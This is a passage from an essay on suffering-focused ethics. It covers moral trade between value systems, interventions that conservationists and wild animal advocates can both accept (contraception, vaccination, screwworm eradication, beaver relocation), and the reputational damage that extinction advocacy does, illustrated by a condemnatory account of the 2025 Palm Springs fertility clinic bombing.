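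The Center on Long-Term Risk advises against cheating even in secret, because one slip could ruin a group's reputation and people may notice deception in ways the deceiver doesn't expect. The center recommends becoming someone who really wants to help other value systems, and admits that this may require "a little bit of faith". This is good advice for people who can't reliably predict whether they will get away with cheating, but it doesn't show that a consequentialist could never be right to cheat.

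The essay also argues that everyone would do better, by their own standards, if everyone followed a norm of helping other value systems when this requires little sacrifice. Each betrayal makes future cooperation a little less likely. The essay acknowledges that one group has only a tiny influence on such norms, but argues that the stakes are high because a more cooperative world could contain much less suffering. Both the influence and the stakes are hard to estimate, so the argument is strongest when cooperating requires little sacrifice.

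Moral uncertainty is another reason to compromise. You might have had other people's values if you had been born with different genes and grown up in different circumstances, and you might still come to share them. Other people's beliefs are also some evidence of what you would believe if you were wiser and better informed. The evidence is weaker if people hold a view only because they have never questioned it. Still, a negative utilitarian who takes seriously the possibility that happiness matters has a reason to protect it even if they get nothing in return. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats moral uncertainty as an extra consideration and thinks the case for cooperation is strong enough without it.

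These arguments also apply to humanity's future. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a compromise in which people whose main concern is suffering accept others' ambition to settle space, and those others focus on reducing the suffering this would cause rather than on making settlement more likely. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space but says he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much.

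Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote one part of the essay, adds a reason to cooperate even with agents whom one can never meet.

### Peace and stable ecosystems

Tomasik's model concerns particular deals, while Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, defends a broader attitude that includes friendliness, respect and a willingness to compromise. As an illustration, he suggests that two factions might each achieve 80 per cent of their aims by compromising and far less by fighting. He also gives reasons to cooperate that don't depend on any particular bargain.

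People who want less suffering already agree with most others about a good deal. Most people want to avoid the worst s-risks, and would support preventing intense suffering if it required little enough sacrifice. Suffering-focused people need the help of this much larger group, so they lose more by antagonising it than they could gain by winning small disputes. Friendliness also makes people more willing to join a movement.

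Vinding's other main reason for compromising is that conflict itself may cause terrible suffering. He thinks the most worrying s-risks probably involve agents who cause harm deliberately, and that most of these would result from conflict or hostility. Polarisation, hatred and a desire for revenge could make such futures more likely. If altruists are needlessly provocative, others might even take revenge by harming the beings the altruists care about. Nobody can measure how much one movement's behaviour affects these risks, and Vinding says it is an open question how best to reduce them. But his argument should matter even to someone who cares only about total suffering.

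Ajantaival (2021), in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, extends this reasoning to nature. He argues that even people who care only about suffering should value stable ecosystems for what they make possible. His reasoning goes like this:

1. People with many different values depend on stable ecosystems for most of their long-term goals.
2. If one group undermined those ecosystems, the others would have reason to fight it.
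3. Conflict could make civilisation more ruthless and competitive.
4. A more ruthless civilisation would be more likely to cause astronomical suffering.

Ajantaival argues that, to the extent that a peaceful civilisation needs stable ecosystems, people who want less suffering should look for agreement on how to help animals within existing ecosystems.

That condition is easy to accept for ecosystems that provide people with water, food and flood protection, but much harder to establish for a remote island that nobody uses. People have replaced forests with farmland in many places without civilisation collapsing, so stability doesn't require preserving every animal population. The argument still applies to a place that nobody uses if its destruction would outrage many people, but then the threat to peace comes from their outrage and might fade if their values changed.

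Anyone who cares only about suffering also has to weigh the reduced risk against the suffering that continues in the meantime. Suppose the worst futures would contain a million times as much suffering as the landscape's animals will ever experience. Preserving the landscape then reduces expected suffering only if it lowers the probability of such a future by more than one in a million. Destroying a single landscape might not change the probability that much, but trying to destroy ecosystems worldwide very plausibly would. Ajantaival's argument is therefore much stronger against a global extinction-seeking strategy than against reducing the number of animals in one place.

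### People with no power to bargain

If the suffering reducers have only a 2 per cent chance of winning, the expected value of a conflict to nature's defenders is 98, so they will refuse a compromise worth 95. The model then leaves the suffering reducers with only their 2 per cent chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to end all sentient life, since their chance of success is far smaller still.

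A weak group may also be able to offer money, votes or volunteers. In this case the suffering reducers need to add only something worth more than 3 points to the defenders, and they would gain 58 points from the compromise. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of a multi-millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He might acquire most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a small group can achieve a lot if it cares intensely about something others care about only slightly.

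Bargaining theory predicts what self-interested parties would accept, but it doesn't establish what people with nothing to offer are owed. A group's inability to stop others doesn't morally justify ignoring its interests. Someone who believes in fairness, or who takes moral uncertainty seriously, may think that nature's defenders should give up 5 points so that the suffering reducers gain 60, even if the suffering reducers have no chance of winning.

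The same applies when the suffering reducers are strong. If they had a 70 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 70 from a conflict and would refuse the compromise worth 60. They might still accept a better offer, but the model gives them no reason to respect the defenders' values once they can safely ignore them. Anyone who rejects extinction only because of gains from trade therefore has a reason for restraint that weakens as their power grows.

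### Do the animals pay for the deal?

Animals take no part in the negotiation, and their interests count in the model only because the suffering reducers care about them. By the suffering reducers' standard, the animals do better under the compromise (60) than they would on average in a conflict (10). They do worse only in comparison with a victory for the suffering reducers, which would probably never come. The compromise also protects the animals if the suffering reducers are wrong and most animals' lives are good.

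Other deals could be much worse for the animals. In Tomasik's example, the animals that disappear first are the ones deep ecologists care about least. Few people admire insects, so whether they survive might have little to do with how bad their lives are. Suffering reducers could also agree to neglect animals in one landscape in return for reducing more suffering elsewhere. A utilitarian might approve, but the animals in the neglected landscape would not benefit.

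Ord recognises that moral trade can make things worse according to the moral views of people outside the deal. He expects the benefits to outweigh such harms if people of all views take part, especially because many trades will also benefit outsiders. But animals can't take part, however popular moral trade becomes. People who negotiate for them should at least ask whether each affected group of animals would be better off with the deal than without it, not just whether total suffering would fall. Someone who thinks killing animals is wrong will go further and refuse any deal that requires it. Ord thinks such limits still leave many opportunities for trade.

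Vinding insists that cooperation doesn't require people to stop defending the victims of extreme suffering. He also warns that people can cooperate too much, out of conformity or fear of confrontation. A group that stopped mentioning animals' suffering to stay on good terms with conservationists would have given up what it was negotiating for.

### Groups that won't cooperate

Tomasik recommends starting with an offer of cooperation and withdrawing help temporarily if the other side doesn't reciprocate. He bases this on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which successful players never betrayed the other player first but responded when betrayed. Successful players also avoided envy. By the same reasoning, the suffering reducers in the landscape example shouldn't reject the compromise just because nature's defenders get 95 and they get only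 60.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that concessions can also invite exploitation. It cites Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans, which it thinks repeatedly won him nothing. It recommends standing firm or going on the offensive when niceness keeps failing. That might mean campaigning openly against the other group, but it doesn't justify violence or sabotage.

It can be hard to tell whether a group has stopped cooperating. If the animals in the landscape don't get healthier, nature's defenders may have broken their promise, or the treatment may not work. A mistaken accusation could lead the two sides to retaliate against each other indefinitely. It helps if both sides agree in advance what each will do and who will check.

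Retaliation should also fall on the people who broke the agreement. If nature's defenders stop funding their share of the treatment, the suffering reducers would do better to withhold something the defenders want for themselves, such as political support or money for other projects. Ending their own part of the treatment would harm the animals instead.

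## Which interventions can conservationists and wild animal advocates both accept?

Conservationists mainly protect species, communities of species, and natural processes such as predation and competition, while wild animal advocates care about every individual that can feel, whether or not its species is rare. A forest in which most young mice starve can therefore be in excellent condition by conservationists' standards and still be terrible for the mice. Tomasik's bargaining model suggests that both groups could gain from a deal, but only if there are measures that improve animals' lives without damaging what conservationists value.

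The philosophers Sandler and Palmer (2025) explain the disagreement to conservationists in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*. They point out that conservationists have often accepted harm to individual animals, for example by killing grey squirrels in Britain and possums in New Zealand. Compassionate conservationists, a reform movement within conservation, want to limit this harm, and the strictest refuse to kill animals for conservation at all. Sandler and Palmer compare these limits with informed consent, which restricts what doctors may do to patients but doesn't change the aim of medicine. Wild animal advocates go further. They want to reduce suffering whatever its cause, including starvation and predation, and to make this the goal of managing ecosystems.

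### What worries conservationists

Sandler and Palmer set out the main criticisms of this goal without taking sides. Many conservationists think that species, wild processes and the history of a place matter for their own sake, so managing land only for animals' welfare would sacrifice much that is valuable. They also doubt that advocates can deliver the promised benefits, because anything that helps one animal is likely to harm its prey or competitors. Advocates answer that whole ecosystems therefore need to change, but an ecosystem in which animals no longer harmed one another might be more like a large zoo.

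Other critics think it is arrogant for a small group of educated and probably affluent people to decide how wild animals should live. Some philosophers regard wild animals as members of independent communities, which people have no more right to reorganise than they do a foreign country.

Sandler and Palmer's most serious criticism is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a view because it leads to an absurd conclusion. If wild animals' lives are very bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare matters more than other environmental values, it seems best to have as few wild animals as possible. The huge loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then look like good news.

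An advocate can avoid this conclusion by rejecting any of the three assumptions. As earlier sections showed, it is very uncertain whether most wild lives are bad, and many people in the field value things besides welfare. Those who accept all three assumptions can't easily dismiss the argument, although they could point out that losing vertebrates may leave more food for insects. Conservationists therefore have good reason to ask advocates which assumptions they hold before agreeing to work together.

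### Fertility control instead of killing

Wildlife managers often shoot or poison animals when there are too many for the land or for the people living nearby. Contraceptives can sometimes limit these populations instead. Managers can give animals hormones, or vaccines that make the immune system prevent pregnancy, by injection, by dart or in bait.

Suppose a park contains 100 deer, and each year 40 fawns join the herd while 20 deer die of natural causes. Managers who want to keep the herd at 100 can shoot 20 deer a year, or they can prevent 20 births by treating half the females with contraceptives. Compassionate conservationists already favour contraception because it avoids killing deer. Wild animal advocates also have Ng's reason to favour it, that fewer births can mean fewer early deaths.

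Contraception is much less useful when managers need to shrink a population quickly. If they prevented every birth in a herd of 100 deer and a fifth of the deer died each year, 51 would still be alive after three years, whereas a cull could halve the herd in one season. The delay may be too long for saplings or rare birds. A sterilised stoat can go on eating the eggs of New Zealand's native birds for the rest of its life.

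In a doctoral thesis at the University of Fribourg, *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, Katz (2025) uses stray cats to show why fertility matters so much. Where nobody controls their numbers, most die as kittens and the adults are often in poor condition. If people only feed the cats or treat their illnesses, the population grows until food or care runs short again. Neutering the cats reduces competition and makes their lives considerably better. But catching every animal, as people do with cats, isn't practical for most wild populations.

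A gene drive might reach far more animals than contraceptives can. It is a genetic element that copies itself, so more than half of an animal's offspring inherit it, and it could spread lower fertility through a population. Nobody has tested one in the wild. Contraceptives that wear off let managers change their minds, but a gene drive might not, so conservationists and advocates who agree on contraception may not agree on gene drives.

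### Vaccination and disease

People have eliminated rabies from some wild populations by vaccinating the animals. They did it to protect humans, and Katz reports the ecological side effects seem to have been fairly mild. Rabies can cause severe symptoms for up to two weeks, while chronic wasting disease in deer can last 15 to 34 months. Katz suggests starting with the diseases that cause the most suffering over time, though researchers first have to find out which those are.

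In a population of stable size, about as many animals die each year as are born, so in the long run a vaccine mostly changes how they die, not how many die. Suppose 100 foxes die in a district every year, including 30 from rabies. If a death from rabies is 10 units bad and any other death is 4 units bad, the total is 30 × 10 + 70 × 4 = 580. If the 30 foxes die in the other ways instead, the total falls to 400. If they starve slowly, at 9 units each, it falls only to 550.

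There might also be more foxes, and so more births and deaths. At 4 units per death, the benefit disappears if deaths rise by 45 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that vaccination is most clearly worthwhile when the disease is much worse than whatever would replace it. They leave out effects on the foxes' prey, which are one reason Sandler and Palmer doubt that even vaccination always improves welfare overall.

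### The New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat warm-blooded animals alive. A female can lay hundreds of eggs in an open wound, and the larvae hatch within hours and burrow into the flesh. Without treatment, the animal may die.

The United States eradicated the screwworm fly in 1966 by releasing huge numbers of sterile males. Wild females that mate with them produce no viable offspring (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). The United States and its partners then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America and released sterile flies in Panama to keep it from returning.

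A simple model shows why the method can work so well. Suppose each female mates once, sterile and fertile males are equally likely to be her mate, and the population would grow R-fold per generation if all the males were fertile. If there are N wild males and S sterile ones, the next generation will contain

R × N × N / (N + S)

wild males. This is smaller than N if S is greater than (R − 1)N. If R is 5, managers need more than four sterile males for every wild one. With 1 million wild males and 9 million sterile ones, the next generation has 500,000 wild males. If managers keep releasing 9 million, the following generations have about 132,000 and then about 9,500, because each wild female is less and less likely to meet a fertile male.

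If there were 3 million wild males, the same 9 million sterile males would not stop them from increasing to 3.75 million. Sterile flies can therefore work well in a small area but fail when managers have to spread them too thinly.

That seems to be part of what is happening now. After a resurgence in Panama and Costa Rica in 2023, the fly spread north and reached Texas in June 2026. According to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026), officials had confirmed 191 infested animals in the United States by 29 November, 104 of them that month. Most were livestock or pets, and two were elk. The count probably misses many wild animals, because nobody inspects deer as closely as cattle.

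Two factories, in Panama and Mexico, produce about 200 million sterile flies a week. In Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026), a Texas animal health official says this isn't enough. A new factory in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April but will take time to reach full production. Officials recorded only seven infestations in August and September, but this is weak evidence that the sterile flies were working, since an entomologist thinks the summer was too hot and dry for screwworms.

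Ranchers, conservationists and wild animal advocates all have reasons to support this campaign. It protects both rare and common animals, and sterile males affect only their own species. Even people who suspect that maggots can feel have little reason to object, because the method prevents offspring instead of killing them. The main doubt is that if more deer survive, more of them may starve, so advocates might want managers to combine the campaign with fertility control.

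### Rescue in disasters

Few people object to rescuing animals from floods, fires or drought. Sandler and Palmer cite an Australian study in which volunteers who cared for rescued marsupials spent an average of 5,300 Australian dollars a year and more than 31 hours a week on them. Conservationists have a strong reason to help when the survivors belong to a rare species.

Katz doubts that rescue improves welfare overall, because a rescued animal eats food that might have fed a competitor. Feeding animals through a hard winter or a drought can also increase the population, so he thinks managers should do it only alongside fertility control.

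How much this objection matters probably depends on the disaster. If a flood drowns half the rabbits in a valley but the grass soon grows back, the rabbits that people save will have enough food. In a long drought, they may not. Rescue also benefits the rescued animal whatever happens to the others, which is enough for people who believe in a duty to help an animal they find in distress, but rescue is much harder to defend as a way to reduce total suffering.

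### Scotland's beavers

Beavers have returned to Scotland, where their dams sometimes flood farmland and block drains. Farmers need a licence from the government's nature agency, NatureScot, to kill them. In 2019, people legally killed 87 beavers, about a fifth of the country's total, according to The Highland Times' *Legal Killing of 1-in-5 Scottish Beavers Spotlights Need for Fresh Approach*. NatureScot and its partners have since moved many more beavers to new homes instead.

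The Independent's *Fewer beavers destroyed as efforts to expand population continue* gives the figures for 2021 and 2022. The later ones come from two NatureScot reports, the *Beaver Management Report* for January 2023 to April 2024 and the *Beaver Management Report* (2025) for the following year.

| Period | Killed | Trapped | Share trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 87 | 33 | 28% |
| 2022 | 63 | 45 | 42% |
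| January 2023 to April 2024 | 8 | 77 | 90% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 23 | 79 | 77% |

Scotland had more than 2,000 beavers by 2024, according to MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site. So people killed only about 1 per cent of them in the latest period, though the population estimates are rough.

Of the 79 beavers trapped that year, 47 went to sites in Scotland and four to a wild site in England. Another 26 went to enclosures in England and Wales. Two died in captivity, one after an anaesthetic and the other probably of cold. NatureScot spent £83,000 on this work, or about £1,050 per beaver, and its partners also contributed.

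Some wildlife officials think moving beavers is cruel. In Oregon, a public utility hired hunters who killed three beavers with bows and arrows in a canal where burrows threatened the banks. According to Eugene Weekly's *Beaver Hunt* (2026), the utility claimed that killing them quickly was more merciful than moving them. A state wildlife agency official says that relocation is extremely stressful, that many relocated beavers die, and that managers should at least move whole families together.

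The Scottish teams try to catch whole families, and few of the beavers die in their care. NatureScot knows of one that a vehicle killed after its release, but there may be deaths it doesn't know about. If many die slowly in unfamiliar places, someone who cares only about suffering might prefer killing them quickly by shooting, while someone who thinks death deprives a beaver of a good life has a much stronger reason to move it.

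There is also a limit to how many beavers Scotland can move. NatureScot found that most conflicts recur in the same places, and warned that the number of killings might not stay low as the population grows. The Independent reported that Scotland could have as many as 10,000 beavers by 2030. If people still had to remove about 5 per cent a year, they would have to find new homes for about 500 beavers annually.

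On 30 October 2026, NatureScot approved the release of up to 15 beaver families in the River Ness area over three years. More than 73 per cent of consultation respondents supported the plan, but FarmingUK's *Farmers face no compensation as River Ness beaver releases approved* reports that farmers will get practical help rather than money if beavers damage their land.

Disease can also interrupt releases. News Anyway's *APHA confirms first UK cases of TB in two wild beavers* (2026) reports bovine tuberculosis in two beavers in south-west England. Live beavers can't be reliably tested for the disease and there is no licensed vaccine for them, so officials have adopted a cautious interim policy on moving them.

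Sometimes the beavers can stay where they are. At Bridge of Earn, near Perth, NatureScot thought other beavers would soon replace any that it removed, so it paid for flow devices, which let water through a dam so that the pond doesn't flood nearby gardens. Nobody has to trap the beavers, and people can take the devices out if they don't work. Some residents still complain about damage to their trees.

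### What each side gets

| Intervention | What conservationists gain | What advocates gain | Who objects, and why | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility control | Smaller populations without a cull | Fewer early deaths, and no shooting or poison | Managers who need quick results | High for temporary contraceptives, low for some gene drives |
| Vaccination | Protection for rare species | Fewer slow deaths from disease | People who value disease as a natural process or expect overcrowding | Fairly high, since the disease can return |
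| Removing the screwworm from a region | Healthier wild herds | Less extreme suffering | People who fear overcrowding, or extinction of the fly | High while the fly survives elsewhere |
| Rescue in disasters | Survivors of rare species | Immediate relief for individuals | People who want nature left alone, and advocates who expect more competition | High for a single rescue |
| Moving beavers | New wetlands and a wider range | Fewer killings | Farmers who bear the losses, and officials worried about stress or disease | Low once the beavers have spread |
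| Flow devices | Beavers and their dams stay | No capture or killing | Neighbours who still lose trees or land | High |

Each side can support most of these measures for its own reasons. The two sides work best together when an intervention changes how people treat animals, or removes one cause of severe suffering, while leaving the ecosystem recognisable.

### Where agreement ends

Sandler and Palmer report that some advocates still hope to turn predators into plant-eaters, now with fertility control for their former prey, or to feed predators synthetic meat. Conservationists who value predation as a natural process will reject these proposals however well they work.

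Katz also rejects eradicating most predators in the foreseeable future, because it could cause irreversible damage. For now, he and the conservationists can agree to leave wolves alone, but his reason, unlike theirs, would weaken if scientists learned to predict the effects of removing them. He cites Horta's observation that the removal and return of wolves in Yellowstone National Park affected so many species that nobody can tell whether wolves make animals' lives better or worse overall. This uncertainty gives advocates reason to be cautious about reintroducing predators as well as removing them.

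Rewilding, which means restoring wild species and processes to a landscape, divides the two sides more immediately. Campaigners want to bring the lynx back to Scotland, starting with perhaps 20 animals. They hope that frightened deer will keep moving and let young trees recover. Wild animal advocates see that fear as a harm, because the deer spend their lives on alert and may have to eat poorer food. The total effect is unclear, since fewer fawns might starve if the deer population shrinks.

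Adding one predator to an existing forest doesn't necessarily increase the total number of animals, but turning bare land into a wetland probably does. Beaver ponds attract frogs and insects, most of whose young die early, so an advocate can support moving a beaver for the beaver's benefit and still worry about the young animals that will die in its pond.

Protecting habitat is one of the main things conservationists do, and it conflicts directly with the aims of advocates who, like Tomasik, generally want fewer wild animals. The two sides can't both get what they want on the same piece of land, so they would have to trade concessions elsewhere.

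It is harder to say whether conservationists and wild animal advocates could both accept deliberately driving a parasite extinct. Sandler and Palmer report that utilitarian advocates would support eliminating the screwworm if this didn't cause more suffering elsewhere. People who think every species has value have a reason to object. But even Arne Naess, the philosopher who founded deep ecology, made an exception for a fly whose larvae live in the nostrils of reindeer. He accepted a presumption against eliminating it, but thought the reindeer's "very prolonged, cruel sufferings" counted for more.

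The screwworm's return strengthens the case for extinction, because regional eradication lasts only as long as people keep the fly out. As a possible compromise, people could eliminate the screwworm in the wild and preserve it in captivity, since the factories that produce sterile flies have to keep fertile ones for breeding. This might satisfy someone who wants the species to survive, but not someone who values its role in nature.

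### Advice for managers who have to decide now

Wildlife managers can't wait for the research that Wild Animal Initiative hopes to see. Katz thinks the suffering in nature is too urgent for them simply to do nothing, but also that they should give extra weight to changes they can't undo. He expresses the value of an intervention as

W − λ × P,

where W is the expected improvement in animals' welfare, λ is the risk of irreversible ecological change, and P is the value of the future opportunities that such a change would destroy. He compares species and soils to Lego pieces that people may need later to build a better ecosystem.

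Suppose P is 2,000. A vaccination campaign with a benefit of 50 and a 1 per cent risk of irreversible change is worth 50 − 20 = 30. Eradicating predators might have a benefit of 500, but with a 50 per cent risk it is worth 500 − 1,000 = −500. If P were 500, eradication would be worth 500 − 250 = 250. Whether a radical intervention is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on P, and Katz admits that managers will have to guess it. Those who doubt that people will ever use these opportunities to help animals will guess a low value.

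Katz recommends looking for interventions with a good ratio of benefit to risk. Besides the worst diseases, he suggests targeting parasites that cause pain but matter little to the ecosystem. His example is the warble fly, which burrows under the skin of deer and cattle but doesn't kill them, so removing it should affect their numbers less than removing the screwworm would. Farmers have largely eradicated the warble fly from domestic herds with no apparent ecological damage, but doing the same in the wild would require new methods, such as vaccines or gene drives.

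He also thinks managers can be bolder in cities, where people have already changed the ecosystem and most species are common elsewhere. Islands and fenced reserves are good places for experiments, since mistakes there are less likely to spread. Some gene drives stop after a certain number of generations, which would make a small trial safer. When managers already plan to restore or transform a landscape, they could compare how well animals would live under each option.

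The philosophers Delon and Purves doubt that anyone can predict the effects of large interventions in something as complicated as an ecosystem. Katz agrees that this is a serious problem but replies that most past disasters, such as the introduction of stoats to New Zealand, came from projects that never aimed to help wild animals. Those disasters are therefore weaker evidence against projects that do have that aim, but they don't show that such projects would succeed. Small trials in enclosed places could provide evidence on whether they would.

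Katz proposes that managers whose first duty is to conservation replace the compassionate conservationists' rule "first, do no harm" with "minimise harm". The original rule can discourage managers from helping animals that are suffering from natural causes. The new one requires them to consider that suffering, alongside respect for animals' autonomy. Katz doesn't say how much biodiversity they should give up to reduce suffering.

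He also acknowledges that most of the interventions he recommends aren't feasible yet. But a wildlife manager could now vaccinate animals against rabies where baits are available, or use contraceptives in a city park instead of shooting animals.

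## How does advocacy or violence aimed at extinction damage the cause of reducing suffering?

The reputational argument against extinction-seeking strategies is that they drive away people who could help those who suffer. Vaccinating foxes or giving deer contraceptives takes scientists, money and official permission, and few people will offer any of these to a cause they associate with killing. Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering therefore has reason not to promote extinction.

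### How the damage happens

The damage could happen like this:

1. Most people know little about suffering-focused ethics, so they judge it by whatever its supporters do or say that reaches the news.
2. A call for extinction, or an attack, leads them to associate concern about suffering with killing.
3. Scientists, donors and officials avoid the subject because working on it could harm their own reputations.
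4. They do less research and change fewer policies, and the animals and people they would have helped go on suffering.

Suppose 100 scientists are considering research on wild animal welfare. Their interest ranges evenly from 1 to 100, and each will start only if their interest is greater than the risk to their career, measured on the same scale. If the risk is 60, 40 of them start. If a pro-extinction attack raises the risk to 80, only 20 do. The attack can deter the other 20 even if they don't think the field is dangerous, as long as they expect their colleagues or funders to think so.

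The people who care most about public opinion also tend to leave first. Those who remain may be worse at noticing how they sound to outsiders, which could put off still more people.

Advocating extinction can damage the cause of reducing suffering even without violence. Wild animal welfare workers' recollections suggest that old proposals to eliminate predators made some academics wary. Advocates of extinction also can't choose who listens to them. Suppose 12,000 people follow an online movement that wants all life to end, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of attacking someone because of it. The chance of at least one attack is about 11 per cent in one year and about 70 per cent over ten. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an almost entirely peaceful movement can become known for violence.

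### Why altruists have more to lose

Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue in *Considering Considerateness* that people who try to do good as a community should be unusually considerate. By this they mean letting other people's wishes guide how you deal and communicate with them. A single friendly or honest act usually does little good directly, but it can do much more indirectly, through your reputation, your community's reputation, and people's trust in each other, both inside and outside the community.

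People who don't trust each other have to spend time and money protecting themselves. If members of a laboratory suspected that a colleague might secretly release an untested gene drive, for example, they would have to restrict access and check each other's work.

Schubert and Cotton-Barratt think effective altruists have a further reason to be careful. Many people already picture utilitarians as callous and willing to break any rule, like Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. If effective altruists behaved that way, they could discredit the idea of choosing good deeds by their results, because people tend to judge ideas by how they work in practice. Suffering-focused people face an even worse stereotype, because since 1958 philosophers have told the story of the ruler who kills everyone.

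Considerateness also has drawbacks: it takes time, and polite people may attract less attention to a neglected problem than rude ones. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt guess that offending people to get attention is rarely worth it for effective altruists, but they call their conclusions tentative. They compare a good reputation to an investment and say it matters more if a community expects to do most of its good decades from now. This applies well to wild animal welfare research, since useful ecological models may be 30 or more years away.

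### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, destroyed the clinic's building and damaged others nearby, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. It injured four other people. The clinic's embryos were unharmed, according to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025).

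Fortune quoted Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, calling the bombing "an intentional act of terrorism". According to PBS's *FBI investigates explosion at California fertility clinic as an act of terrorism*, he also said that the attacker's writings expressed "nihilistic ideations". A few days later, The Washington Times (2025) reported an FBI spokesperson as saying that investigators believed the attacker was motivated by antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. In June, the Department of Justice also named promortalism, roughly the view that it is better to die sooner than later.

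The extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, cited in *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025), explains that nihilists reject morality, whereas efilists believe they have a moral duty to end suffering by ending life. According to *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025), the attacker used "promortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably. He also said he had mental health problems, so his beliefs may not have been the only cause of the attack.

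Reddit closed its main efilist forum within hours of the attack. Baxter (2025), in *Was ‘efilism’ the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?*, reports that the forum had more than 12,000 members. By the next day, someone had opened a replacement with a notice that efilism didn't encourage violence. A few hours later, a post there directed readers to another new forum, which called for the extinction of all life as quickly as possible.

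Federal agents arrested a second man, aged 32, in early June, after Poland deported him to the United States. Prosecutors accused him of supplying materials for the bomb and charged him with providing support to terrorists, which carries a sentence of up to 15 years. Authorities said the two men had met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation (Scripps News, *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*, 2025). The second man died in federal custody on 24 June (Mallin and Sarnoff, *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody*, 2025), before he could be tried.

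### People with very different views

| Group | What they think | What they would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent promortalists | It is better for everyone to die sooner | Some think killing is justified |
| Efilists who reject violence | All sentient life should end | Persuade others, with no clear peaceful way to end animal life |
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Humanity should die out because it destroys nature | Ask people not to have children |
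| Antinatalists such as David Benatar | It is wrong to have children | Argue for this, without force or legal bans |
| Suffering-focused organisations | Reducing suffering should have priority | Do research, cooperate with others and try to prevent the worst futures |

Writers disagree about what promortalism is. Pozzoli describes it as the belief that ceasing to exist is desirable, and says that its supporters oppose harming others. Baumgartner defines it as the belief that sentient beings should die sooner, whether or not they choose to. By Pozzoli's account, a bomber who wants to kill other people isn't acting as a promortalist.

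Efilism has both violent and non-violent supporters. The closed forum had rules against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects that its moderators set them partly to avoid trouble with Reddit. Several prominent efilists had justified violence, played it down or directly called for it. But the YouTuber who apparently gave the movement its name denounced the bombing the next day.

It is hard to reject violence while aiming to end all sentient life. Humanity could in principle die out voluntarily if people decided not to have children. But animals can't make that decision, and people who disagree with the goal wouldn't consent to extinction. An efilist can sincerely oppose violence, but listeners who accept the goal may notice that persuasion will never achieve it.

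Antinatalists don't have this problem to the same degree. Benatar, a South African philosopher and the best-known antinatalist, argues that existence always brings serious harm, whereas people who never exist can't miss the good things in life. His argument is about whether to create someone and doesn't imply that people already alive should die. The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism* recounts that when a colleague announced she was pregnant and someone pressed Benatar on whether he was happy, he said he was happy for her.

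In The Philosophical Salon, Benatar objected to how the press had presented his view after the bombing. He pointed out that the attacker called himself a promortalist, and that promortalism is much more clearly connected to a supposed justification for killing than antinatalism is. He had repeatedly opposed violence in pursuit of antinatalism. He also thinks people should have a legal right to have children, even though he considers it wrong, just as they should be free to say things that are wrong to say. In a 2021 interview that Baumgartner cites, he had already expressed disdain for ecofascists, who want to eradicate humanity, or much of it, to protect nature.

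Suffering-focused organisations don't have to be antinatalist, and they published their case against violence before the bombing. Vinding argued for cooperation in a 2020 essay that cites the paper on considerateness.

### Who got the blame

The attacker wanted publicity for efilism, which Pozzoli thinks was the main purpose of the bombing. He got it, but much of the coverage treated his beliefs as a much wider danger. The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* presented the attack as the product of a philosophy. Five days after the bombing, Hollis's *Antinatalism* (2025) condemned antinatalism as a whole and called for its eradication in the subtitle.

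Some of the blame fell on suffering-focused ethics. Futurism traced promortalism to negative utilitarianism, which it described as limiting human suffering while maximising pleasure, a definition much closer to classical utilitarianism. Readers new to negative utilitarianism could have come away misunderstanding it and associating it with a bombing.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, draws the connection more carefully in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. Torres says that most antinatalists, including Benatar, reject violence, and that efilism has perhaps a few hundred supporters. The closed forum had 12,000 members, but some may have joined out of curiosity or to argue.

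Torres also claims that negative utilitarianism underlies efilism and requires its supporters to destroy the world. The strict theory does require this of Smart's ruler, but not of a real person whose attempt would probably fail. Torres distinguishes antinatalists who favour persuasion from those who favour force, but doesn't draw the same distinction among negative utilitarians.

Articles like these show that people who reject killing can still become associated with it. They don't show how many donors, scientists or officials changed their minds as a result, so the support for the later steps of the mechanism comes from plausible reasoning and the experience of the wild animal welfare field.

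The bombing also increased hostility between people with opposing views on having children. Simone Collins, a prominent campaigner for higher birth rates, told Baxter that she regularly received death threats from antinatalists. She was increasingly worried about her children's safety and expected further attacks. If such fear makes people less willing to compromise, it could increase the risk of the conflicts that Vinding thinks may lead to the worst suffering.

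Some antinatalists had seen the danger before the attack. About eight months earlier, a member of a forum for antinatalists who don't hate parents shared a screenshot of others discussing whether parents should be murdered. Members who object in this way can protect potential victims and antinatalism's reputation, but they can do little about forums they don't run.

### If humanity's survival might be bad

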